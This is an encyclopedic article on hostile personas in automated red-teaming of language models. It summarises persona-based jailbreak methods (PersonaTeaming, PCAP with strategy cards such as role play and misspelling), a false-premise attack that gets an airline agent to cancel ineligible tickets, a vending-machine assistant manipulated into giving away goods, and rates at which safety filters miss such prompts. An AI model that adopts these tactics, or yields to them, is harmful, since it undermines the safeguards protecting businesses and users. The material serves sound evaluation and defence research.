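# Hostile Personas in Red-Teaming and Adversarial User Simulation

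## What a hostile persona is and how a red-team test works

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI assistants, the tester sends inputs that might draw out something the developer wanted to prevent, such as an insult, a leaked password, or a refund that company rules forbid. People did this work by hand at first, but other language models now do much of it, and developers often give those models personas. A persona is a description of a person, including their background, motives, skills, and manner, that a model acts from. A hostile persona is one whose aims or conduct work against the system under test. It may be a fraudster, a flatterer, or a customer who has lost patience.

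### One test, from goal to verdict

An airline's customer-service assistant is a convenient example because the worst outcome is a cancelled ticket. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built a red-team test of such an assistant on top of τ-bench, an existing set of simulated customer-service tasks. The target model (the model or agent being tested) can talk to a customer and use software tools to look up and change reservations. It is also given a written policy that forbids cancelling some tickets.

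The test starts with a goal, which here is to cancel a reservation that is not eligible for cancellation. The persona is little more than a traveller with a cheap fare and a change of plans, and tactics add detail to it. One model reads the policy and picks out the clauses that would block the cancellation. Another invents a false premise, such as that the traveller bought insurance, and a third lists facts the traveller should not mention, such as the fare class. The attacker model, the language model that writes inputs meant to make the target fail, takes these instructions and opens the conversation by asking for the cancellation and mentioning the insurance. If the target checks the booking and declines, the attacker can try the claim again later, within a limit of 30 turns. The target may instead accept the claim without checking it and call the cancellation tool.

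The judge is the model, program or person that decides whether the target's response counts as a failure. In this test, an attack succeeds only if the target carries out a forbidden action. To list the forbidden actions, Nakash and colleagues gave the airline requests to an assistant with no policy, noted every action that a rule-following assistant would not have taken, and inspected the differences by hand. Of 50 airline tasks, 20 contained a violation worth testing for. If an assistant gets confused and calls the wrong tool, it has failed its customer, but the attempt counts as a failed attack because the attacker has gained nothing.

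The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge marks as successful. The choice between the two can change the result considerably. With OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both attacker and target, the scheming traveller succeeded in 70.0% of attempts but achieved 85.0% of the goals at least once, because each goal got four attempts. A plain simulated customer, who asked for the same forbidden things with no plan, succeeded in 42.5% of attempts, so the traveller's success rate reflects the assistant's weakness as well as the scheme.

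### Prompting a role and training it in

A developer can give a model a role by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting adds the role to the text the model receives before it answers. This does not change the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour), so the role does not carry over to a new conversation without the instruction. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on examples or with a reward, and changes its weights, so the behaviour can then appear without any instruction.

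Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried both on the same task. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (weights), was the attacker, and a chatbot version of it was the target. The attacker wrote a question, the target answered it, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text judged the answer. With a one-line prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone, the attacker produced half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker, first on questions that had worked and then by reinforcement learning, which gave higher rewards for replies the judge rated more offensive. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of questions succeeded, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had found one trick and kept using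 it. Someone looking for many different faults in a chatbot might well prefer the attacker with the lower success rate.

Neither version of that attacker had a persona. An attacker model needs a goal and a way to learn whether it reached that goal, but it doesn't need a persona. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes another attacker without one. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and the defender (the target) improve against each other. The attacker earns reward for causing a valid failure, and the defender earns reward for resisting while still finishing its original task. Prompted attackers also remain common. Some are helpful-only models, which their developers trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

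### Attackers, manipulators and difficult customers

Hostile personas cover three rather different simulated people, and the difference lies in what each one wants.

An attacker has a harmful goal, such as obtaining dangerous instructions or somebody else's data. One method is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Another is prompt injection, in which text, often hidden in material an agent reads, makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Wallace and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the user types the attack into the chat to override the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, where the attack is in a web page, a file or a tool's output. A persona is of little use in an indirect attack because nobody needs to converse with the target.

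A manipulative user wants something ordinary that a rule denies them. The traveller with the imaginary insurance is one example. The same request would be fine from another customer, so a filter for dangerous content won't catch it, and the target has to know the rule and check the facts. Generic tricks do badly in this setting. When Nakash and colleagues tried a well-known general-purpose jailbreak on the airline assistant, it succeeded in 35.0% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for simply asking. With 20 goals and four attempts at each, that is a difference of six attempts out of eighty, which is too small to show that the jailbreak hurt, but it plainly did not help.

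Other personas are difficult users with legitimate requests, whom Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) call non-collaborative in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. They built a user simulator, a language model that plays the user in a conversation with the target assistant. It works from a goal, an instruction and the conversation so far, and it can show four difficult behaviors. The simulated user asks for things the assistant cannot provide, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. It makes small talk and complains if the assistant ignores it. It gets angry after delays or failures, and it sometimes sends incomplete messages such as "Book train, 2". The simulator must still convey the whole request, because otherwise a failed booking might be the simulator's fault. One component therefore tracks which details the user has already given and makes sure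 the rest are given before the conversation ends. The researchers also regenerated any conversation in which something essential was missing.

A target fails against an attacker or manipulator if it does as asked, but it fails with a difficult customer if it doesn't get the job done. An assistant that refused everyone would pass every test with an attacker and be useless to someone trying to book a train. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its attacker, notes that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack. OpenAI therefore also checked whether its hardened models had started refusing legitimate requests, and reported that they had not.

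Real cases do not always fit one category. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its own office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at that same price, and to cancel another customer's order. A manipulative customer would want the low prices, but cancelling someone else's order looks more like an attack.

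### Uses, and where the method came from

Developers use hostile personas to generate attacks, stress-test assistants before and after release, and produce safety training data. The same transcripts can serve more than one of these purposes. For example, OpenAI used GPT-Red both to measure how well its models resist prompt injection and to write attacks for training GPT-5.6.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States. The computer security field adopted the practice of modelling an adversary, and language-model researchers borrowed it from there.

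*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, is the usual reference point for human red-teaming of language models. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in open conversation on topics the workers chose. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and the researchers used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness. They then used the scores to filter the assistant's replies or as the reward for training it. Models trained with this reward were harder to attack at larger sizes, but the other types showed no such trend.

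The study also shows the limits of a human red team. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks. The workers rated their own success, and the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. Earlier the same year, Perez and colleagues had argued that hand-written tests are few because they are expensive, and that a model could write many more. The questions their model wrote were themselves offensive less often than those written by paid human adversaries. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models find different failures and should work together.

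A hostile persona adds a character to a threat model. Designers have long used personas to keep a particular kind of user in mind while they plan a product, and *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extends the practice to red-teaming. The threat model comes from security work and sets out what an adversary wants, what the adversary can reach and what would count as success. The hostile persona in the airline test consists almost entirely of a threat model.

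The 2022 results describe models that developers have long since replaced, so their percentages don't describe present systems. Figures in this field become outdated within months. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The early studies remain useful for their test design and the trade-offs they found.

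### A loosely defined word

Feffer and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of the term. The exercises differed in who did the attacking, what they were looking for, how long they had and what they disclosed afterwards. All six found problematic behaviour, and none stopped a release. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including "undesirable system behaviors". Under that definition, a test with a simulated customer who mistypes a train booking might count as red-teaming, although it involves no adversary. Feffer and colleagues still think "red-teaming" is useful as an umbrella term. They use the phrase "security theater" to criticise people who offer red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern.

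Practitioners also differ on what red-teaming is. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), people at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while a risk-management expert described something closer to content moderation done in advance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that automated methods blur the line between red-teaming and ordinary safety benchmarks. Two studies can both be called red-teaming and have little else in common, so a success rate means little without knowing the attacker's goal, the attacker's access and who or what judged the results.

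### What the evidence has to settle

A higher score for an attacker with a persona does not prove that personas find more failures, because the persona usually comes with other help. When Nakash and colleagues removed the component that devises the deception, the success rate fell from 70.0% to 46.6%, not far above the plain customer's 42.5%, so most of the advantage came from having a plan. A fair test of personas would use the same attacker, with the same information and number of tries, and change only who it pretends to be.

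A red-team test also has to show that the failures it finds are real, which depends partly on how they are judged. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. When they ran eight of the field's judges on the same outputs, the judges disagreed, in one comparison even about which of two models was more vulnerable. It also depends on how realistic the attacker is. The airline attacker could read the full policy, which a real customer may not be able to do, and a simulated fraudster may lie better or worse than a real one.

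What researchers release partly determines whether red-teaming tools spread the capability they imitate, and researchers have made different choices. Ganguli and colleagues published their whole collection of attacks so that others could learn from it. Nakash and colleagues planned to redact the details of their attack and share them with affected parties on request. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, separate from the models it deploys. Withholding attacks or tools does less to limit the spread if an outsider can do similar work with an uncensored model, which is a public model whose refusals someone, usually a third party, removed after release.

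Prompting a model to play a hostile persona leaves its weights unchanged, but fine-tuning it for the role changes them and could cause emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. One countermeasure, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model shows less of it once the instruction is removed. A developer who keeps the attacker model isolated may not care much about the training's other effects, but they matter far more if the same model also answers customers.

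## Benchmark experiments that give automated attackers an identity

Two research teams added personas to automated attackers that already worked without them and measured the difference. Deng and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, started from a method that collects many different attacks. A team from IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin started from one that keeps rewriting an attack until it works. Both report higher success rates with personas, but as in the airline test, the attackers also got other help, in this case extra tactics or more searching.

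### Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus

An automated attacker judged only on success tends to settle on one trick, like the word "invisible" in the experiment by Perez and colleagues. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by keeping an archive of prompts in a grid. The rows are risk categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm, and the columns are attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

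The program takes a prompt from the grid and has a language model rewrite it for a chosen category and style, a step called mutation. It sends the new prompt to the target, and if the new prompt does better than the one already in that cell, it replaces it. Prompts compete only within their own cell, so one strong trick cannot replace all the others. This general approach is called quality-diversity search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts it with most evolutionary algorithms, which work towards a single best solution, and describes Rainbow Teaming as its first use for attacks on language models.

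Someone has to choose the grid's categories in advance, and the number of cells limits the number of prompts, although a single run still yields hundreds. The method also needs a lot of computing power and is poor at finding a prompt for one particular request. Samvelyan and colleagues see these last two weaknesses as partly an advantage, because they make the method less attractive to someone with a specific harmful purpose.

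*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed the limit of one prompt per cell. The program starts with 100 prompts from existing benchmarks, generates 20 rewrites in each round, and keeps every rewrite that scores above a threshold and differs enough in wording from the rest. Deng and colleagues used this improved version as their baseline and added personas to it.

### How PersonaTeaming chooses a persona

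Each cell in the grid specifies a prompt's topic and style but not its speaker. Deng and colleagues added a speaker by giving the rewriting model a description of a person and telling it to rewrite the harmful request as that person would think and talk. They used free descriptions rather than adding a fixed list of personas as a third dimension of the grid, because a model can infer a tone, motive, situation and pretext from a few lines about somebody.

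The personas are either "red-teaming experts" or "regular AI users." The expert descriptions give a name, age, job and location, then concentrate on professional background and useful skills. The regular-user descriptions concentrate on identity and daily life, with entries for sex, race, city, politics, religion and wealth. The researchers wrote two of each by hand: a political strategist and a historical revisionist for the experts, and a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor for the regular users. The harmful aim comes from the seed prompt, the existing request that the model rewrites, and nothing in the descriptions of the mother or the yoga instructor is hostile.

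The program can also invent personas as it goes along, in three steps:

1. A model reads the seed prompt and writes a new persona of the chosen kind to suit it.
2. A judge model scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well each suits the prompt. It considers background, behaviour, the match between skills and topic, and whether the persona offers an unusual angle.
3. The new persona replaces the current one if its score is at least as high.

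A new persona therefore wins a tie, which according to Deng and colleagues stops the search from sticking with one high-scoring persona. Each score is a model's prediction of how good the persona will be at harmful rewrites. The target plays no part in the scoring, so a persona can be selected without ever having drawn a harmful reply.

### Nine conditions and six targets

Deng and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba (72 and 7 billion parameters) and two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They drew up to 150 seed prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used the same prompts in every condition. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and also judged the replies, including its own.

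The nine conditions were RainbowPlus alone, RainbowPlus with each of the four handwritten personas, RainbowPlus with each kind of generated persona, and each kind of generated persona without the grid's categories and styles. ASR here is the share of attempts that drew a reply the judge marked as unsafe. The diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how much vocabulary the prompts share, so a higher score means less repetition.

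| Condition | Mean ASR (share of attempts) | Mean diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| With the political strategist | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| With the historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| With the stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| With the yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| With generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |
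| Generated experts, no grid | 0.190 | 0.510 |
| Generated ordinary users, no grid | 0.142 | 0.535 |

The historical revisionist raised the mean success rate by 68%, and the generated experts raised it by 46%. Deng and colleagues consider the generated experts the best compromise because they also produced more varied prompts than the baseline. Ordinary-user personas had almost no effect on the success rate, with the two handwritten ones slightly below the baseline and the generated ones slightly above it.

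Using a fixed expert probably reduces variety more than these means show. Averaging Deng and colleagues' scores for the six targets gives 0.543 for the revisionist and 0.498 for the strategist, both lower than the means they report. The measure is also rather shallow, because a diversity score based on vocabulary counts two prompts as different attacks even when they exploit the same weakness in different words.

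The results without the grid show why success rates should be reported with a measure of diversity. Against the larger Qwen model, generated ordinary users without the grid succeeded in 21% of attempts, compared with 10% for the baseline. But their diversity score was only 0.10, because the rewrites had converged on text close to the seed prompts. With the grid, the diversity score was 0.65 and the success rate was 11%.

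### Why the 2025 headline was larger

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported improvements in success rate of up to 144.1%. It tested one target, GPT-4o, with 2,000 attempts in each condition (200 rounds of ten rewrites). The historical revisionist persona again did best, with a success rate of 0.28 against a baseline of 0.11. The 2026 version reports the same figures for GPT-4o and adds five other targets, and the average gain drops to 68%.

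Part of the difference arises because a modest gain in percentage points is a large percentage increase over a low baseline. The rest depends on the target model. The revisionist added between 12 and 17 percentage points on the OpenAI and Qwen models but only 3 on each Gemini model. Generated experts added 7 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro but none on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rate was 0.19 with or without them.

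The wider test also reversed one earlier finding. On GPT-4o, every persona added to RainbowPlus had beaten the baseline, including the mother and the yoga instructor at 0.13 each, but across six targets those two fell below it. The tables give a single success rate for each condition and target, with no margin of error, so a difference of a point or two means little.

### Motives and demographic details

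Deng and colleagues tentatively suggest that a persona's stated motives and goals raise the success rate, while demographic and everyday details such as age, job and family raise variety. Their results broadly fit this explanation. Both handwritten experts and both sets of generated experts beat the baseline, and the generated ordinary users had the highest diversity score.

The expert personas include more than motives. The strategist's description lists skill at psychological manipulation and at spreading misinformation, which are closer to tactics. The instructions for generating personas also differ. They tell the model to make an expert who is particularly effective at producing harmful versions of the prompt, or an ordinary user who is not an expert and will produce "interesting" versions. An attacker with an expert persona would therefore probably do better even if motives had no effect.

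In the 2025 version, Deng and colleagues suggest that the revisionist, the most successful persona, did well because it moved requests into earlier historical periods. They note that RainbowPlus already had a "historical scenario" attack style that does the same. The words most typical of successful prompts from RainbowPlus alone were also about historical figures and eras. The persona may therefore have worked largely by applying one good attack style to everything, although its prompts did vary that style more widely.

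The stay-at-home mother persona has a full set of demographic details but still scored below the baseline on diversity. Inventing new personas during the search raised diversity for experts too, from at most 0.580 with a fixed expert to 0.632. Changing the persona often may matter more for diversity than filling in its religion and income. A cleaner test would add or remove a single persona's motive and keep its age, job and city the same.

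### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

The second experiment builds on Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) (Mehrotra et al., 2024), which pursues one harmful goal at a time. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi et al., 2026) describes TAP as a search for the prompt *p* that maximises *E(p, T(p))*, where *T(p)* is the target's reply and *E* is a judge's score of the prompt and reply.

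The attacker model begins with one prompt and proposes several rewrites. A filter removes any that have drifted from the goal, and the rest go to the target. The judge scores each reply, with 10 meaning complete success. The program keeps the best-scoring prompts and discards the others (the "pruning"). The attacker then rewrites the remaining prompts after being shown their history and scores. In these experiments, the attacker wrote three rewrites of each prompt and the program kept at most ten prompts from one round to the next, so a round could add at most 30 new prompts. The search ended at the first success or after ten rounds.

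TAP only needs to send prompts and read replies, as any outside user of a chatbot can. Morasso and colleagues say its weakness is that it relies heavily on role play.

### What PCAP adds to the search

Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, give a longer account of the same method, PCAP. It adds four things to TAP.

The first is a set of personas, six in the main experiment. A model writes two characters from the same random details, one of whom must have questionable ethics, and the program discards the well-meaning one. The paper mentions doctors and curious students as possible attackers, but this rule leaves only disreputable characters. The published example is a 60-year-old transport manager who traffics antiquities, knows how to launder cryptocurrency, and keeps a parrot that imitates diplomatic speeches.

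Another model then rewrites the harmful goal to fit the persona's life and interests. Morasso and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for this because their first choice, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, refused to rephrase harmful content.

Each persona also receives strategy cards. A card describes one way of getting round a refusal, gives examples, and explains why they work. The twelve strategies include role play, historical settings, persuasion and deliberate misspelling. In the main experiment, each persona got two randomly chosen cards, and its instructions allowed it to combine them but not to use any other strategy.

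Finally, each persona gets its own TAP search with a separate list of up to ten surviving prompts. The six searches run in parallel, and all stop in the first round in which any succeeds.

### Results for five attackers

Morasso and colleagues chose GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, as the target because it is comparatively hard to attack. It also generated the personas and judged the replies. The attackers were Llama 3.3 70B, two IBM Granite models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. The 50 goals came from AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests, and each figure averages three runs.

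In this experiment, the ASR is the share of goals for which the search found at least one working prompt. Deng and colleagues used the share of attempts that succeeded, which is a much harder standard, so PCAP's 97% is not comparable to PersonaTeaming's 26%. Between 3.7% and 8.0% of PCAP's individual prompts worked. The last column below shows successful prompts divided by queries, meaning prompts sent to the target. Each cell lists TAP's number first, then PCAP's.

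| Attacker model | ASR (share of goals) | Successful prompts per goal | Queries per goal | Successes per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% → 97.3% | 0.72 → 2.98 | 56.2 → 90.3 | 1.3 → 3.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% → 98.7% | 1.05 → 1.98 | 37.2 → 169.1 | 2.8 → 1.2 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% → 98.0% | 0.43 → 2.41 | 69.5 → 135.6 | 0.6 → 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% → 100.0% | 1.24 → 4.18 | 29.8 → 88.0 | 4.2 → 4.8 |
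| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% → 99.3% | 0.79 → 2.49 | 53.1 → 99.1 | 1.5 → 2.5 |

With PCAP, all five attackers reached nearly every goal. The weakest, Granite 4.0 H Tiny, gained the most, going from well under half the goals to almost all of them. It uses only about a billion of its parameters at a time. Kimi K2.5 had already reached 94% of the goals with plain TAP, so it had little room to improve.

Morasso and colleagues also ran the prompts through two separate safety filters, which are models that flag harmful requests. Of the prompts that had worked on GPT-OSS 120B, between 64% and 87% got past IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, and between 66% and 96% got past Meta's Llama Guard 3, depending on the attacker. These results are a useful warning about the filters, but they provide little evidence about personas because there is no matching figure for prompts from plain TAP.

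### Strategy cards and personas compared

Morasso and colleagues ran an ablation, leaving out parts of their method to see what each contributed. They compared plain TAP, TAP with strategy cards, TAP with six personas, and the full method, using Llama 3.3 70B and Granite 3.3 8B as attackers.

With Llama 3.3 70B, strategy cards without personas produced nearly all of the full method's gain in attack success rate. Cards alone raised the rate by 34.7 points, compared with 39.6 for the full method in the main results and 37.0 in the ablation. With Granite 3.3 8B, cards alone produced 7.3 of about 10 points. Personas mainly raised the number of successful prompts per goal, by 1.42 for Llama and 0.42 for Granite, while cards hardly changed that number.

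Personas might still raise the success rate, especially on harder goals. Cards had already brought Llama to about 92% of the goals here, two or three goals out of 50 short of the full method, which left personas little room to help. The large jump in success on these goals came from telling the attacker how to argue.

The personas may also not be the cause of the extra successful prompts. Using six personas means running six searches, while plain TAP runs one. All six searches stop in the round of the first success, so a goal usually has several working prompts only if several turn up in that round. Six searches will produce this result more often than one, whatever personas the attacker uses. The experiment lacks a control that runs six parallel searches with no persona, or with the same persona in all six.

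As further evidence of variety, Morasso and colleagues report that successful prompts from TAP relied mostly on role play, while those from PCAP were spread more evenly over the strategies. A chi-square statistic measuring the distance from a perfectly even spread averaged 6.38 for TAP and 1.87 for PCAP. But the program assigns the cards at random and tells each attacker to use nothing else, so one would expect a more even spread from the cards alone.

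### How much of the gain is extra search

PCAP sends the target more queries than TAP with every attacker, and more tries will find more failures. A simple check is to compare queries per successful prompt. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, TAP needed about 78 queries per success (0.72 successes per goal in about 56 queries) and PCAP needed about 30 (2.98 in about 90). With Granite 3.3 8B, TAP was more efficient, needing about 35 queries per success (1.05 in 37) while PCAP needed about 85 (1.98 in 169). A tester who pays per query would get more successes for the money from PCAP with the Llama attacker and from TAP with the Granite one.

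Morasso and colleagues attribute the difference to the attackers' capacity. When they increased the number of personas from 3 to 15, Llama achieved more successes per query and Mixtral's rate stayed about the same. The Granite models used many more queries for few extra successes, probably because they kept producing similar prompts. With three personas and two cards each, Granite 3.3 8B reached 87.3% of goals, no better than its 88.7% with plain TAP. Giving each persona more cards had little effect on any attacker.

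The obvious control would be to run TAP several times per goal until it had used as many queries as PCAP, but Morasso and colleagues projected TAP's performance instead. They assumed that its ratio of successes to queries with Granite 3.3 8B would hold over as many searches as PCAP had personas. They treated this projection as an upper bound on what TAP could do, although TAP's ratio with Kimi K2.5 was higher. The projection is a rough reference for efficiency, but it cannot show how many more goals TAP would have reached with a larger budget.

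A side experiment comes closer to an equal-budget test because PCAP discarded any new prompt that was too similar to another before sending it to the target, which cut queries sharply. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, PCAP used 61.8 queries per goal and reached 94.6% of goals, while TAP used 56.2 and reached 57.7%. With Granite 4.0 H Tiny, PCAP used 70.0 and reached 96.1%, while TAP used 69.5 and reached 41.0%. Extra queries cannot be the main explanation for those two attackers' results. PCAP again did badly with Granite 3.3 8B, using 95.6 queries per goal and reaching 87.3% of goals, while TAP used 37.2 and reached 88.7%. The comparison still favours PCAP somewhat, since TAP had no such filter and the attacker has to write even the prompts that PCAP discards.

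A change in the instructions makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. TAP's instructions include a phrase of agreement that the target's reply is supposed to begin with. Some attackers repeatedly demanded that phrase, so Morasso and colleagues removed it and reran PCAP, and the success rate rose by 1 to 17 points. The PCAP results above are from the version without the phrase, while the TAP results appear to come from the original instructions.

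With the phrase left in, PCAP still reached more goals than TAP with every attacker except Granite 3.3 8B, which reached 81.2% with PCAP and 88.7% with TAP. PCAP's efficiency suffered more. In the main table, four of the five attackers got more successes per query from PCAP than from TAP, but with the phrase left in, only Llama 3.3 70B and Granite 4.0 H Tiny did, the latter barely. Some of PCAP's apparent efficiency therefore comes from deleting a phrase that presumably would have hindered TAP too.

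### Newer targets and replication

All the targets in the two main experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The only newer target is Qwen 3.5 9B, released in February 2026. Morasso and colleagues attacked it and two older small models, Granite 3.3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then used PCAP's prompts to train all three to refuse. Before that training, every attacker reached every goal on the two older models. On Qwen 3.5 9B, the Llama 3.3 70B attacker reached 90.7% of goals, Granite 4.0 H Tiny 61.3% and Granite 3.3 8B 48.7%.

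The near-perfect scores against GPT-OSS 120B thus did not carry over to Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer and much smaller model, at least for the weaker attackers. Morasso and colleagues give no TAP results for Qwen 3.5 9B, so it is unknown whether personas and cards helped TAP against that model.

Both sets of results come from the people who designed the methods, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Replication would be especially useful for PersonaTeaming, because the gain varied so much between targets and the same model wrote and judged all the attacks.

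### Stereotyped personas

Deng and colleagues warn that the personas their program writes can be "fairly stereotypical". They worry that a description built from race, religion and income can become a caricature, and that testers may start to treat marginalised groups as tools for breaking a model, even though the test is partly meant to protect those groups.

Their stated purpose is to audit whether a model is equally careful and equally helpful when the same request comes from a rural retiree, a non-native English speaker or a stay-at-home parent. The aim is sound, since unequal treatment would be a defect in the model, but their experiment does not quite test for it. The persona changes the request as well as the voice, so when one persona gets more harmful replies than another, the cause may be the request. Such an audit would have to keep the request the same and vary only the signs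 of who is asking.

The scoring step could also make the problem worse. For an ordinary user, the program fills in race, religion, politics and wealth, and then a model scores how well that person suits a harmful request. If the model associates a group with a type of crime, it could give the stereotyped persona a higher score, and the search would keep it. Deng and colleagues do not report how often this happened. PCAP's character generator records a country of birth and keeps only the disreputable character. In the published example, a man born in Peru is a smuggler. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but anyone using a pool of such characters would need to check it for stereotypes.

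Deng and colleagues recommend that personas describe what people do and their circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, and leave out claims about what a group is like. For high-stakes subjects, they want someone from the relevant community to review the persona or help write it. They also advise testers to check who is missing from the pool and to report the personas that failed to draw harmful replies along with those that succeeded. In their own results, the failures include the mother and the yoga instructor, who on average drew fewer harmful replies than an attacker with no persona.

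## How attack success is counted, and how the count can mislead

With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, PCAP's success rate against GPT-OSS 120B was 6.5% if one counts prompts and 97.3% if one counts goals. Morasso and colleagues report that only 437 of 6,740 candidate prompts worked, but nearly every goal had at least one that did.

### Repeated attempts at one goal

The gap between 6.5% and 97.3% comes mostly from repetition. If every attempt at a goal has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

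1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 5% and *n* = 60, that chance is about 5%, so the attacker reaches the goal about 95% of the time. A tester could report a success rate of 5% per attempt or 95% per 60 attempts for the same attack on the same model.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a published comparison in which one method got far more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for their method and 31% for an older one. Their method drew 392 replies for each goal, using different settings for how the target picks its words, and kept the most promising reply. The older method got one reply per goal. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the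 time, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

Repeating a plain request is also a surprisingly strong attack. In a test from the same paper, Llama 2 7B Chat received 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues scored 88% with about 50 tries, though under a different judge. A persona attack that gets dozens of tries per goal therefore needs to beat dozens of plain requests to show that the persona helps. PCAP's ablation did not include this baseline.

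### What independence assumes

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Tree search deliberately breaks both assumptions, because the attacker rewrites its prompts after seeing how they scored. The chance of success may rise as the attacker learns, or every branch may get stuck on the same bad idea. A search that stops at the first success also uses most of its prompts on the difficult goals, which lowers the success rate per prompt.

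Goals also differ in difficulty, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose 5% of all attempts succeed. If every attempt has a 5% chance regardless of the goal, 60 attempts at each goal will achieve about 95% of the goals. If attempts at one goal in twenty always succeed and attempts at the others never do, 60 attempts at each will still achieve only 5%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for these differences by giving each goal its own fixed chance of success and estimating how those chances are spread across goals. The method still assumes that attempts are independent. From 100 attempts per goal, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

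They also found that the better attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower success rate than another attack, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt, but a higher one by 15 attempts. Single-attempt rates would therefore rank the two incorrectly for anyone planning to make 15 attempts.

### Goals that are not harmful

A success rate also depends on what the attacker asks for, and it misleads when it counts answers to harmless requests as successful attacks. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that, of the ten requests on political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. In some categories,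 models had "failed" on 80% to 94% of requests without any jailbreak.

### False alarms add up

Repeating an attack gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, as well as giving the attacker more chances to succeed. Suppose a target never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies. After 60 independent attempts at each goal, the chance of at least one false alarm per goal is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. The tester would report that the attack reached about 70% of its goals, even though it reached none.

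A 2% false-positive rate is a fairly moderate assumption. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best judge, JADES, wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other as successes. The second set contained no outright refusals, which are easy to judge, so the rate in an ordinary search might be lower. Older methods did much worse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a false-positive rate of 23% for a rule-based judge.

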